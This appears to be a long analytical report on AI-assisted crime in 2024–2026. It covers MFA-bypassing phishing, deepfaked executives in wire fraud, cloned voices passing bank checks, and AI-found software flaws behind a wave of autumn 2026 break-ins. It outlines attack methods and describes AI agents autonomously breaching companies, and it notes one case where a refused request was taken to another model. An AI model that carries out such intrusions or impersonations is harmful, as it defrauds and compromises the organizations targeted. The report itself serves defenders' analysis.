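In April, Microsoft warned that a campaign linked to the service had affected more than 340 organizations in five countries, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA*. *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September, Microsoft's count for the whole service was more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organizations. The two counts may not cover the same activity, so they don't give a growth rate. They also don't show how many of the criminals used the AI features or how much money they took. Still, in *Viewpoint*, Woods (2026), who works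 for the insurer Coalition, sees the service as a sign that automation is helping to drive up email-fraud claims.

EvilTokens also got around MFA. Smart televisions and meeting-room equipment often have no keyboard, so Microsoft lets users approve them by entering a short code on its website from another device. EvilTokens used this process to trick people into approving a criminal's session. Because victims used Microsoft's real page, the address was correct, and even a security key would have worked as normal and let the criminal in. Okta reports that some attackers have moved to this method from fake login pages. Card criminals similarly changed methods when chips protected payments in shops.

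The remedy requires no purchase. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) summarizes Microsoft's advice to switch off this way of signing in wherever possible and make exceptions only for equipment that needs it. Microsoft had given much the same advice in February 2025, after a suspected Russian group used the method. Its customers had a year's warning before EvilTokens appeared, though many administrators may not have known whether any of their equipment depended on this method.

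In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners took the service offline with a court's authorization and seized 50 websites. British police arrested two men and later released them on bail.

### Vendors and their defaults

A vendor can change a security setting for all its customers, so that each organization doesn't have to do it separately. Google and the software-sharing site GitHub both expanded two-step verification without having to persuade users that phishing was a serious threat. Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people and reported that hijackings of their accounts had fallen by half. GitHub required a second login step from many of its contributors in 2023, and about 95% of them complied.

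Vendors also have reasons to wait. A customer who can't log in may complain or leave, while the customer bears most of the loss from a stolen password. In the spring of 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of up to 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that stores business data. The affected accounts did not use MFA, which Snowflake offered but did not require. That October, Snowflake made MFA the default for people logging in to new customer accounts with a password, and gave existing customers longer to adopt it.

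Passkeys have spread quickly among consumers. Amazon says more than 500 million of its customers use them, up from 175 million in October 2024, according to the FIDO Alliance's site. Businesses are further behind. Okta, which runs logins for many companies, found that about 70% of its customers' workforce users had MFA in January 2025, but only about 14% used a phishing-resistant, passwordless method. Companies that pay for a login service probably do better than most. In the UK government's 2025 survey of security breaches, only 40% of businesses said they required two-factor authentication for their networks or applications.

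Even these figures overstate the protection. Many websites that accept a passkey also accept a password and a typed code, so a fake page can ask for those instead. Cloudflare's keys worked in 2022 because the company had stopped accepting anything weaker.

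## Deepfaked voices and faces in payment fraud

A hardware key stops an employee from logging in to an imitation website, but it doesn't stop an employee who is already logged in from sending money at the request of a caller who sounds like the chief executive.

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier €220,000 within the hour, and he did. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) reports that the criminals needed only commercially available software. The executive grew suspicious when the caller rang again from an Austrian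 number to ask for a second payment.

Companies therefore had a public example by September 2019. In September 2023 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published joint guidance on deepfake threats to organizations, including criminals posing as executives.

Four months later, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. He had doubts but set them aside, Fortune (2024) reports. On a video call he saw the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The police received a report on 29 January 2024 and told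 the public within days, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), but Arup did not confirm that it was the victim until May. It said that the fraud had not compromised its internal systems, so its security software had nothing to detect. The employee discovered the scam when he raised the payments with headquarters, according to Dezeen, and doing so a week earlier would have prevented the loss.

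The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert on deepfakes on 13 November 2024. FinCEN (2024) had seen a rise since 2023 in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes, often involving forged identity documents. The alert discussed deepfaked executives in only one sentence, supported partly by press coverage of the Arup case, so on this kind of fraud it mainly described a loss that had already happened.

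The alert's findings on identity documents may matter more in the long run. Criminals had opened bank accounts with AI-generated documents, then used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. Herley had argued that a shortage of money mules limited cybercrime more than the difficulty of stealing did, and accounts opened with forged documents could partly replace mules.

### Larger thefts by the same method

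In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller with the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction, and Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers. Fideuram sent €95 million. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and the banks declined to comment. The sources said that about €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

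American prosecutors described a similar method in November 2026, when they unsealed an indictment of three men. The title of the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the administration's new term for AI. The men allegedly took about $129 million. They targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An accounting employee would get an email from the "CEO" about a confidential deal, then a phone or video call from an AI imitation of the CEO, who passed the employee on to a lawyer. AI made the hardest impersonation easy, but people still did much of the rest. One of the accused, Jacob Soall, allegedly played most of the lawyers from a handwritten script.

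Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists losses of US$11.6 million at a British financial technology company, US$4.8 million at a Missouri hospital system and US$2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank. The total in the title is in Australian dollars. The allegations remain unproven, and extradition requests for the three accused men are pending.

Most such thefts are probably smaller. Woods, of the insurer Coalition, described a claim from 2026 in which an employee joined a Microsoft Teams call with a deepfake of the parent company's CEO. The supposed CEO discussed a confidential acquisition in Asia and sent the employee to a fake outside law firm. The employee signed a non-disclosure agreement, checked the payment instructions with the fake lawyer and sent $190,000 to Hong Kong. That is less than the British energy firm lost in 2019 and close to the loss from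 an ordinary email fraud. Coalition's 2024 claims for email compromise with a fraudulent transfer had an average initial loss of $185,000 (Claims Journal, 2025).

### A defense older than the threat

In January 2015 the FBI was already advising companies to confirm large transfers by telephone, through a channel agreed in advance and separate from email. Requiring a second person to approve a payment is a much older control. Neither control requires new equipment or the ability to recognize a fake.

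A call-back works because the employee places the call. A criminal with a cloned voice can ring an employee, but cannot answer the real executive's phone without also hijacking the number. An employee who treats an incoming call as confirmation of an email has therefore not verified the email. The employee in the Coalition claim tried to verify the instructions, but did so with a lawyer the criminals had supplied, so that check failed too.

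The Fideuram case shows that a callback can also fail, less obviously, if it goes to the wrong person. The finance department had received a genuine order from the chairman, who would have confirmed it if called. The call needed to go to Messina, whose supposed request had started the transaction. A second approver can fail for a similar reason, if that person approves whatever the chairman has already approved.

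Asking a question that only the real person can answer is a reasonable way to check a caller's identity. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received messages and a call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up.

The third control is a delay before the first payment to a new payee. Scammers depend on urgency, and the delay lets a doubtful employee ask a colleague. Stopping a payment that is still in the sender's bank is also much easier than recovering it later. Fideuram got more than half its money back because it noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks abroad. Coalition recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds in 2025, an average of $202,000 per incident, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity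 Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. But in 2024 only about a quarter of the relevant claims led to even a partial recovery.

Coalition's data allow a rough estimate of whether calling back saves money. Email compromise made up 31% of its claims in 2025 and struck 0.47% of policyholders. Funds transfer fraud, in which a criminal gets a company to misdirect a payment, made up another 27%, which implies a rate of about 0.41%. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives an average loss of £83,000, or about $110,000, for the transfer frauds that began with a compromised mailbox. If the average is the same for all transfer frauds, the average policyholder loses about $450 a year to them. Suppose a small firm adds or changes 30 payees a year and spends five minutes calling each one. At $40 an hour, the calls cost $100, so they pay for themselves if they stop one fraud in four.

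Calling the supposed sender to confirm a payment request also works against scams that don't use AI. *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) described a chief executive who sent $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after criminals impersonated his chairman on WhatsApp. The report mentions no cloned voice or face, but a call to the chairman would have exposed the scam whether or not the criminals used one.

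### Why staff skip the check

Externalities explain little of the delay here. Britain's refund rule covers consumers, very small businesses and charities, so a company of Arup's size bears its own loss. Insurance is not dependable either. The law firm Kennedys warns in *Deepfake deception* that many cyber policies require a failure of network security, and that an insurer may argue that a convincing impersonation is not one. Coalition did handle its customer's claim, but a finance director who has never read the policy closely could be wrong about who would pay. Some companies went without a cheap defense even though they stood to bear most of the loss.

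The scam discourages checking. Soall's script allegedly included language to persuade victims not to discuss the deal with colleagues. A non-disclosure agreement also gives employees who take confidentiality seriously a reason not to ask anyone. Real acquisitions are often secret and hurried too, so the request doesn't look absurd.

Deference adds to this. In *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026), a technology journalist argues that staff find it hard to refuse a boss and fear trouble if they do. Calling back amounts to telling the chief executive that the voice on the phone might not be genuine. Senior people are vulnerable too. The victims at Fideuram and in Singapore ran their own companies, but each believed the request came from a superior or a peer. A firm can make calling back much less awkward if the chief executive tells staff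 that the rule has no exceptions, even for the chief executive.

A firm's own experience can also make the risk look small. At a rate of 0.41% a year, a typical policyholder would suffer one transfer fraud in about 240 years. An accounts clerk might make hundreds of call-backs over a career and find that every request was genuine. Each call would feel like wasted time, and the first time the clerk skipped one for an urgent payment, it would probably do no harm. Hertwig and colleagues found the same pattern in people who learned the odds by pressing buttons.

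Surveys give only indirect evidence of whether an attempted fraud changes a firm's habits. In the UK government's survey, more businesses said that reports of incidents in general had helped improve their security than said the same of an incident of their own. That suggests news of the Arup fraud may have led many firms to tighten their payment rules without losing anything first. The men in the American case allegedly approached thousands of companies from 2024 on, and most of those companies presumably never paid. But the record would not distinguish firms that already required call-backs from firms that began requiring them after reading about Arup, because no theft occurred in either case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each firm when it adopted the rule and when it first received a fake call.

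### Voice recognition at banks

Some banks use software to verify callers by voice. A customer records a phrase such as "my voice is my password", and on later calls the software compares the speaker with the recording. This is quicker for the bank than asking security questions, whose answers criminals can often buy or look up. HSBC launched such a system in Britain in 2016, and the following year a BBC reporter's twin brother got past it by imitating him.

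In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a recording he had made using an AI voice service. The bank replied that it knew of the threat and had not seen criminals use a synthetic voice against its customers. This base-rate argument had some merit, because a criminal would have needed a sample of each victim's voice as well as personal details, and easier frauds were available. But the bank was relying on what criminals had done in the past, and Cox had shown that AI now made it much easier to imitate a customer's voice.

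Legislators responded quickly to voice cloning, and regulators more slowly. In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, then chairman of the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to six large financial companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, to ask how they protected voice authentication against cloned voices. New York's Department of Financial Services published guidance in October 2024 advising firms to avoid authentication by text message, voice or video and use methods that deepfakes cannot imitate, such as security keys. FinCEN issued a federal alert the following month, which Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024) treats as a sign of the same concern.

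FinCEN's advice differed slightly, however, in that it recommended live checks, in which a customer confirms their identity by audio or video, as well as phishing-resistant logins. It conceded that criminals might generate the responses, but expected some to make mistakes or to claim technical problems and ask to use another channel. A live check can catch a careless forger opening an account, but it is poor proof that a caller owns an existing one.

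In November 2024 a BBC reporter, Shari Vahl, used a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, where Cox had demonstrated the problem 21 months earlier. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize large transfers.

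The end of this delay is harder to date than its beginning, because banks do not have to announce that they have withdrawn a login method or explain why. A bank can also keep the voice check but give it less weight than the customer's phone or recent behavior. A fake voice is much less dangerous if it can only open a balance inquiry than if it can authorize a transfer. Demonstrations rarely show whether a bank lets a voice authorize transfers, because reporters stop once they have reached their own accounts.

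### What insurers' records show

If criminals were using AI to commit many more frauds, insurers should be receiving more claims. Woods reports that the overall frequency of Coalition's cyber claims stayed relatively stable from 2022 through 2025. Email compromise was the exception, with claim frequency rising by 30% in late 2025 and continuing to rise in 2026. The increase was 15% for 2025 as a whole, which fits a rise concentrated in the last months of the year.

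Woods attributes part of the increase to AI but does not say how much. If the frequency would otherwise have stayed level and AI caused the entire 30% rise, the extra claims made up 23% of email compromise claims in late 2025 (0.3 divided by 1.3). That is a rough ceiling on the share of claims AI caused. It does not count frauds that criminals would have committed anyway but may have used AI to carry out. The FBI's figure, which ties 1% of losses from business email compromise to AI, is closer to a floor, because it depends on victims noticing the AI.

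None of this measures deepfakes. Woods uses "business email compromise" for cases in which an attacker gets into a mailbox, and the AI he describes writes phishing messages, steals credentials and searches inboxes. An attacker who deepfakes a chief executive on Teams doesn't need access to a mailbox, so Coalition would presumably class the theft as funds transfer fraud. In 2025, 52% of funds transfer fraud claims began with a compromised mailbox. Deepfake cases would be among the other 48%, along with frauds that used ordinary phone calls or imitated email addresses.

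The average loss from email compromise fell by 28% in 2025, to $27,000. This more than offset the 15% rise in claim frequency, so the cost per policyholder fell by about 17%. Coalition credits stronger security and faster responses. It has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells both, but quick reporting does help banks recover money. Another insurer, Chubb, says AI has helped reduce claims by improving detection, though it also finds that AI lets attackers move faster and reach more companies.

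### Forecasts and recorded losses

Articles about deepfakes most often cite a 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte, which projected that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to as much as $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The $12.3 billion covered fraud of every kind, nearly all of it committed without deepfakes, but many writers present the projection as a forecast of deepfake losses.

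Deloitte's $40 billion forecast, read correctly as a forecast of total fraud losses, was accurate at first. It assumed growth of 32% a year, and losses reported to the FBI's internet crime center rose by about a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion. But total losses can rise for many reasons, and reported losses from business email compromise, the category where scams using fake executives should appear, have hardly changed. They were $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. The FBI tied $893 million to AI across all types of scam in 2025, about 2% of Deloitte's $40 billion.

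That figure is certainly too low. Three American companies in the indictment lost a total of $12.7 million: the hospital system, the bank and a pet food maker, which lost $5.2 million. If those thefts all took place in 2025, they would equal two-fifths of the $30 million in email compromise losses that the FBI tied to AI that year.

Palmer cites Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, which counted more than $1 billion in losses to deepfake fraud in 2025, up from $35 million in 2020. A thirtyfold rise is plausible because the tools improved so much, but a few cases can dominate such a total. Fideuram's transfers alone were $108 million, three times Surfshark's figure for all of 2020. Thefts also become public late. Fideuram's loss became public seven months after the first message, and the alleged $129 million scheme had been running since 2024 when prosecutors announced it. Counts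 for recent years will therefore keep rising as old thefts come to light, even if thefts do not become more frequent.

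## AI-found software flaws, from the warnings of April 2026 to the attacks of October

Counts of deepfake fraud lag partly because victims take months to come forward. Break-ins through software flaws leave records sooner, and in 2026 they followed an unusually clear warning. On 7 April, the AI developer Anthropic announced that its newest model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By the end of October, at least one security company was turning away hacked businesses because it had no staff left to send.

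### A restricted release and a joint warning

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, so no patch exists for it. Finding one used to require expertise that few people had. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of them within a few weeks with almost no human help, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

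Anthropic kept the model off the market but gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source groups. This would give the partners time to repair their software before such abilities spread to less careful developers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

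In 2025 the NCSC had already forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates. That forecast concerned flaws that already had a patch, whereas Anthropic was mainly worried about flaws that nobody had found yet. The October attacks mostly resembled the NCSC's forecast.

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months." NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) advises executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. According to CyberScoop, they expected the hacking abilities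 of the most advanced models to be broadly available within the year, even if AI companies tried to restrict them.

### What the head start achieved

By early June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each on average. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The slow part was now checking each flaw, reporting it to whoever maintained the code, and writing and distributing a patch. If a software maker had 200 serious flaws and its engineers dealt with five a week from the day of Anthropic's April announcement, they would finish in January 2027. Many partners also used the model to write patches, which presumably sped up the work.

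vibecodehq's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* reports that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April. That figure says little about how fast the partners worked, because most of the flaws were only weeks old. Nobody has published a comparable figure for October.

The partners are the clearest early defenders in this case, but unlike other organizations, they received free use of a tool and a list of specific flaws in their own products. An engineer who knows which line of code is broken can fix it that week, while a hospital manager who reads that AI will transform cyber risk has no such obvious task.

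The head start reached few organizations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools, so the 200 or so in the program were at most about one in a thousand. A software maker's patch also protects only the customers who install it.

Restricting the models also hampered defenders. When AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the company asked a closed model for help, but its safeguards blocked the request. According to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face then defended itself with GLM 5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model. Anthropic opened its strongest cyber tools to a wider group of vetted security professionals on 6 October, after the attacks had begun.

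### Banks, insurers and other companies before October

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of several large American banks, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, to discuss AI-enabled hacking. Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) cites the meeting as a sign of how seriously officials took the threat. Banks seldom disclose what they repair, so it is hard to tell how much the meeting changed. JPMorgan Chase at least had access to the model as a launch partner.

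Insurers kept competing for customers. In June the security company SentinelOne expected the average cyber premium to fall by another 11% in 2026, although the broker Aon had recorded 38% more incidents the year before, a count that also includes technology companies' professional errors. Some insurers were adding exclusions for losses from AI, but customers can't tell from a falling price that the risk is growing. SentinelOne also estimated that insurers were denying more than 40% of cyber claims, mainly because customers lacked required safeguards or reported too late. If so, insurers had become much stricter than those who told MacColl and colleagues that they preferred to keep their customers. But a customer who learns about a missing safeguard from a rejected claim has already suffered the loss.

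Axios reports that the large companies still debating what to buy in August were choosing between attack simulations, tools that search for flaws, hired testers and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Security teams were also busy working out how their own staff could use AI safely.

Smaller firms' responses are the hardest to trace. Before the warnings, 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and no published survey shows whether the warnings raised that share. In November the NCSC was still complaining about underinvestment. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that operators of critical infrastructure needed to use the help on offer and invest much more.

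The nonbinding Five Eyes statement asked boards to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility, but boards faced no deadline and no penalty for ignoring it.

### The attacks

On 25 September a hacker launched AI agents against the websites of more than 1,200 companies. Over the next few weeks, without further work from the hacker, the agents broke into about 100 of the companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per successful break-in. At the $100 of labor per attempt in the earlier example based on Herley's argument, the same campaign would have cost $120,000. The hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the attack did not require the model that Anthropic had held back in April.

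Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that by 12 October Japan's ruling party was calling the situation "a state of emergency in cyber space". Later that month, retailers, restaurant chains, an airline and a university hospital disclosed possible leaks.

The most alarming flaw was in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found two critical weaknesses that could let an attacker take over the computer hosting a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects posts by people who dealt with the flaw, which give a fairly exact timeline. Dan Lorenc, whose company supplies ready-built open-source software, heard on Friday 16 October that a PHP problem was coming. That night his team independently found the same flaw by giving an AI model a short, general instruction.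 Amazon later reported attacks exploiting the flaw from 17 October.

The PHP Foundation announced that it would release patches on 21 October at 14:00 UTC, and asked everyone involved to keep the details secret until then. The details became public more than six hours early, and Lorenc apologized for sending out repaired versions ahead of time. An early release protects the customers who receive it but can also show attackers where the flaw is. Still, secrecy was already less effective than it used to be, since Lorenc's own team had found the flaw in an evening with only a general question.

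European governments took websites offline that day, as did a game publisher and the operators of forums and hobby sites. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages, came under attack during the night. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for the outdated versions of PHP they were running, tested the fixes with simulated attacks and had the site back in less than a day.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and civilian federal agencies must fix any flaw on it by a set date. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that CISA added the PHP flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October. Three days is short compared with the two weeks that the 2021 directive creating the catalog allowed by default for new flaws. But CISA acts on evidence that attackers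 are already using a flaw, and on 21 October it had said it had seen none. The order came nine days after the earliest attacks Amazon reported and five days after the patch, and it did not apply to companies.

The PHP patch did not exist when the attacks began, so website owners could not have installed it in time. The avoidable delay came after someone noticed the 14-year-old bug in 2024 and nobody thought it significant. That was probably a fair judgment when turning an obscure bug into a working attack took a specialist's time. Maintainers now have to wonder which other bugs on their long lists of minor ones AI has made dangerous.

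On 29 October, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft differs from most of the AI-driven attacks with which commentators group it. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was that the tool belonged to the victim. Faster patching would probably not have stopped the theft.

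The same day, the Israeli security company Sygnia, which investigates break-ins, ran out of available staff. It turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June, its chief executive told Reuters. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes calls from an American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company, and then several European businesses.

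### How large was the wave?

Satter also surveyed 16 companies that respond to incidents, sell technology or provide insurance. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) gives the broker Marsh's count of incidents reported by its clients. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give figures published by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission on the break-ins that businesses had reported to it.

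| Who counted | Earlier period | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 security, technology and insurance firms | October 2025, or the rest of 2026 | Each firm's own count | Up 30% to 100% at many firms |
| Marsh, for its clients | 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May | 105 in the last two weeks | 2.2 times as many |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 303 reports in September, about 10 a day | 830 in the first 16 days, about 52 a day | About 5 times as many per day |

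All three counts rose, but they measure different things. The firms in the Reuters survey chose different periods for comparison, and security companies benefit from news of a crisis. Their figures could also be too low, because a company that is turning victims away can't count the attacks it never investigates, so its total stops rising when its staff are fully occupied.

If Marsh's incidents were independent, chance would almost never produce a jump from 48 to 105. But they may not be, because attackers who break into one cloud provider can reach many of its customers, so a single attack can appear as dozens of incidents. Marsh's figures also don't show whether it had more clients in October than in May. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's North American cyber practice, said AI could account for a significant number of the incidents but did not say what share.

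The same problem affects the Japanese count. *Double Trouble* notes that attacks on cloud providers increasingly affect several companies at once, and Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to a growing number of breaches through suppliers. The often-repeated total of 260 million affected people counts many of them more than once. But the regulator's count omits banks and telecoms companies, so the true number of incidents is higher. Most were fairly small, with 588 of the 830 October reports each involving fewer than 100,000 people.

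The Japanese count ended on 16 October, the day before the earliest PHP attacks that Amazon reported, so the PHP flaw, the most famous of the month, explains none of the fivefold rise. Reports had stayed below 200 a month from April to June, passed 200 in July and kept climbing. Managers could have used this early sign, but the regulator had never published such preliminary figures before and released these only at the end of October.

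The NCSC described a marked rise since September without giving a number, but it did explain how the attacks worked. Criminals had adopted software originally built for security testers, which directs AI models to search a target for weaknesses, and ran it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin reports that these tools work fast and search exhaustively but are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. This complicates every count in the table, because some of the increase may come from attacks that victims discover sooner. A noisy AI agent can trigger an alarm the same day, while a careful human intruder may stay hidden for months.

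There is strong evidence that break-ins increased sharply, but weaker evidence of how much. A doubling would fit Marsh's figures and the upper end of the Reuters survey. Japan may have had a worse month than other countries, or its count may include more duplicates. None of the counts measures how much money the victims lost.

### Would ordinary good practice have stopped the attacks?

The NCSC judged that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and said that none of the weaknesses exploited was new. It was describing the attacks that organizations had reported to it since September. Most people did not know about the PHP flaws until October, but that is consistent with the agency's statement if those flaws accounted for few of the reported attacks.

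Good practice is harder than it sounds, because an organization has to apply it everywhere. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, access keys and machines, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being neglected at any moment. A human intruder with time to check 20 of them would find a neglected one about 2% of the time, while an AI agent that checks all 1,000 would find one about 63% of the time. According to the NCSC, an attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

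The agency was right that each weakness was preventable, but a company could do the basics well by the standards of 2024 and still be breached. A company with only 100 things to protect, each as well maintained as before, would have a 10% chance of a lapse instead of 63%. Removing unneeded accounts and disconnecting old machines, the first step on the Five Eyes list, may therefore be worth more than checking all of them more often.

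Good practice also affected how sites coped with the PHP flaw. Sites on a current version could install the official patch, but the Internet Archive was running old versions and had to create its own fixes. A plan for taking a site offline helped too, because closing it for a few hours was the only complete protection until the patch arrived.

### Why the warning moved some and not others

Patching requires staff, and the companies that most needed to speed it up often had the fewest. An AI developer's announcement did not give them more. Even before Mythos became public, organizations needed a median of 32 days to fix exploited flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about 54% of them over the year, according to Verizon's 2025 breach report. Some of the software these companies depend on is also short-staffed. During the PHP emergency, volunteers ran one widely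 used source of PHP updates, and the Foundation at first told users not to count on it that day.

Managers also had good reason to be careful, because a patch can break a working system. Suppose installing a patch without testing has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, an average loss of $5,000. Testing it for two weeks avoids that loss but leaves the flaw open. If attackers have a 0.05% chance of getting in during those weeks and doing $5 million of damage, the delay costs an average of $2,500, so the company should test first. If the chance is 0.5%, the delay costs an average of $25,000, and the company should install the patch at once. Many companies set their testing periods when attackers needed weeks to exploit a new patch. Those periods were reasonable then, but the companies kept them after attackers became faster.

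Some executives distrusted Anthropic because it was selling products against the danger it warned about. Its partners would pay for the model after their free credits ran out, and in the spring it released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests patches. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that AI developers were promising an "AI easy button" that did not exist. Antani sells a competing product, but he still advised companies to strengthen basic defenses, as the NCSC did. Distrust of Anthropic was therefore a poor reason to put off patching, even if it was a reason not to buy the company's tools. The governments' warning did not settle the question for skeptics either, because the agencies cited no intelligence that wasn't already public.

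Companies also received advice that seemed to conflict. In June the Five Eyes agencies urged them to use AI in their defenses. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes separate guidance in which the same countries' agencies warned that AI agents can behave unpredictably and often have too much access to a company's systems. A company can follow both by giving a defensive agent narrow permissions, but a security chief with a dozen products to compare could reasonably conclude that waiting was safest. A week before the June statement, the US government had also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, so companies abroad were being told they needed tools they might not be able to get.

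Experts blamed the spread of damage in Japan partly on organizations' slow decisions, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*. For example, a website manager who needs three approvals to take a site offline may not get them all before an attacker gets in.

Even people who followed AI closely expected more time. Mowshowitz describes a small conference in mid-October where many participants predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to 12 months. The PHP emergency came the following week. Anthropic had predicted in June that rivals would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, so a company planning around that forecast would have aimed to be ready by December at the earliest. The forecast may have been right about when those models would arrive, but the attacks began sooner.

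### The price of hurrying

Lake quotes Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defense. Yang expects the imbalance to be temporary, because AI may eventually install urgent patches without interrupting a site. Until then, sites can patch faster mostly by testing the patches less.

Between 11 and 17 November, outages struck Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The NSA outage has the clearest connection to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,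 attributed it to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

Clayton also told Americans to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service", according to *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026). *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain 'resilient'* (Parks, 2026) reports that he blamed updates to AI models and computing. *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages as Systems Undergo Upgrades* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he predicted trouble as companies and agencies replace aging systems. Those causes are broader than patching, and companies would have to replace their old systems at some point anyway.

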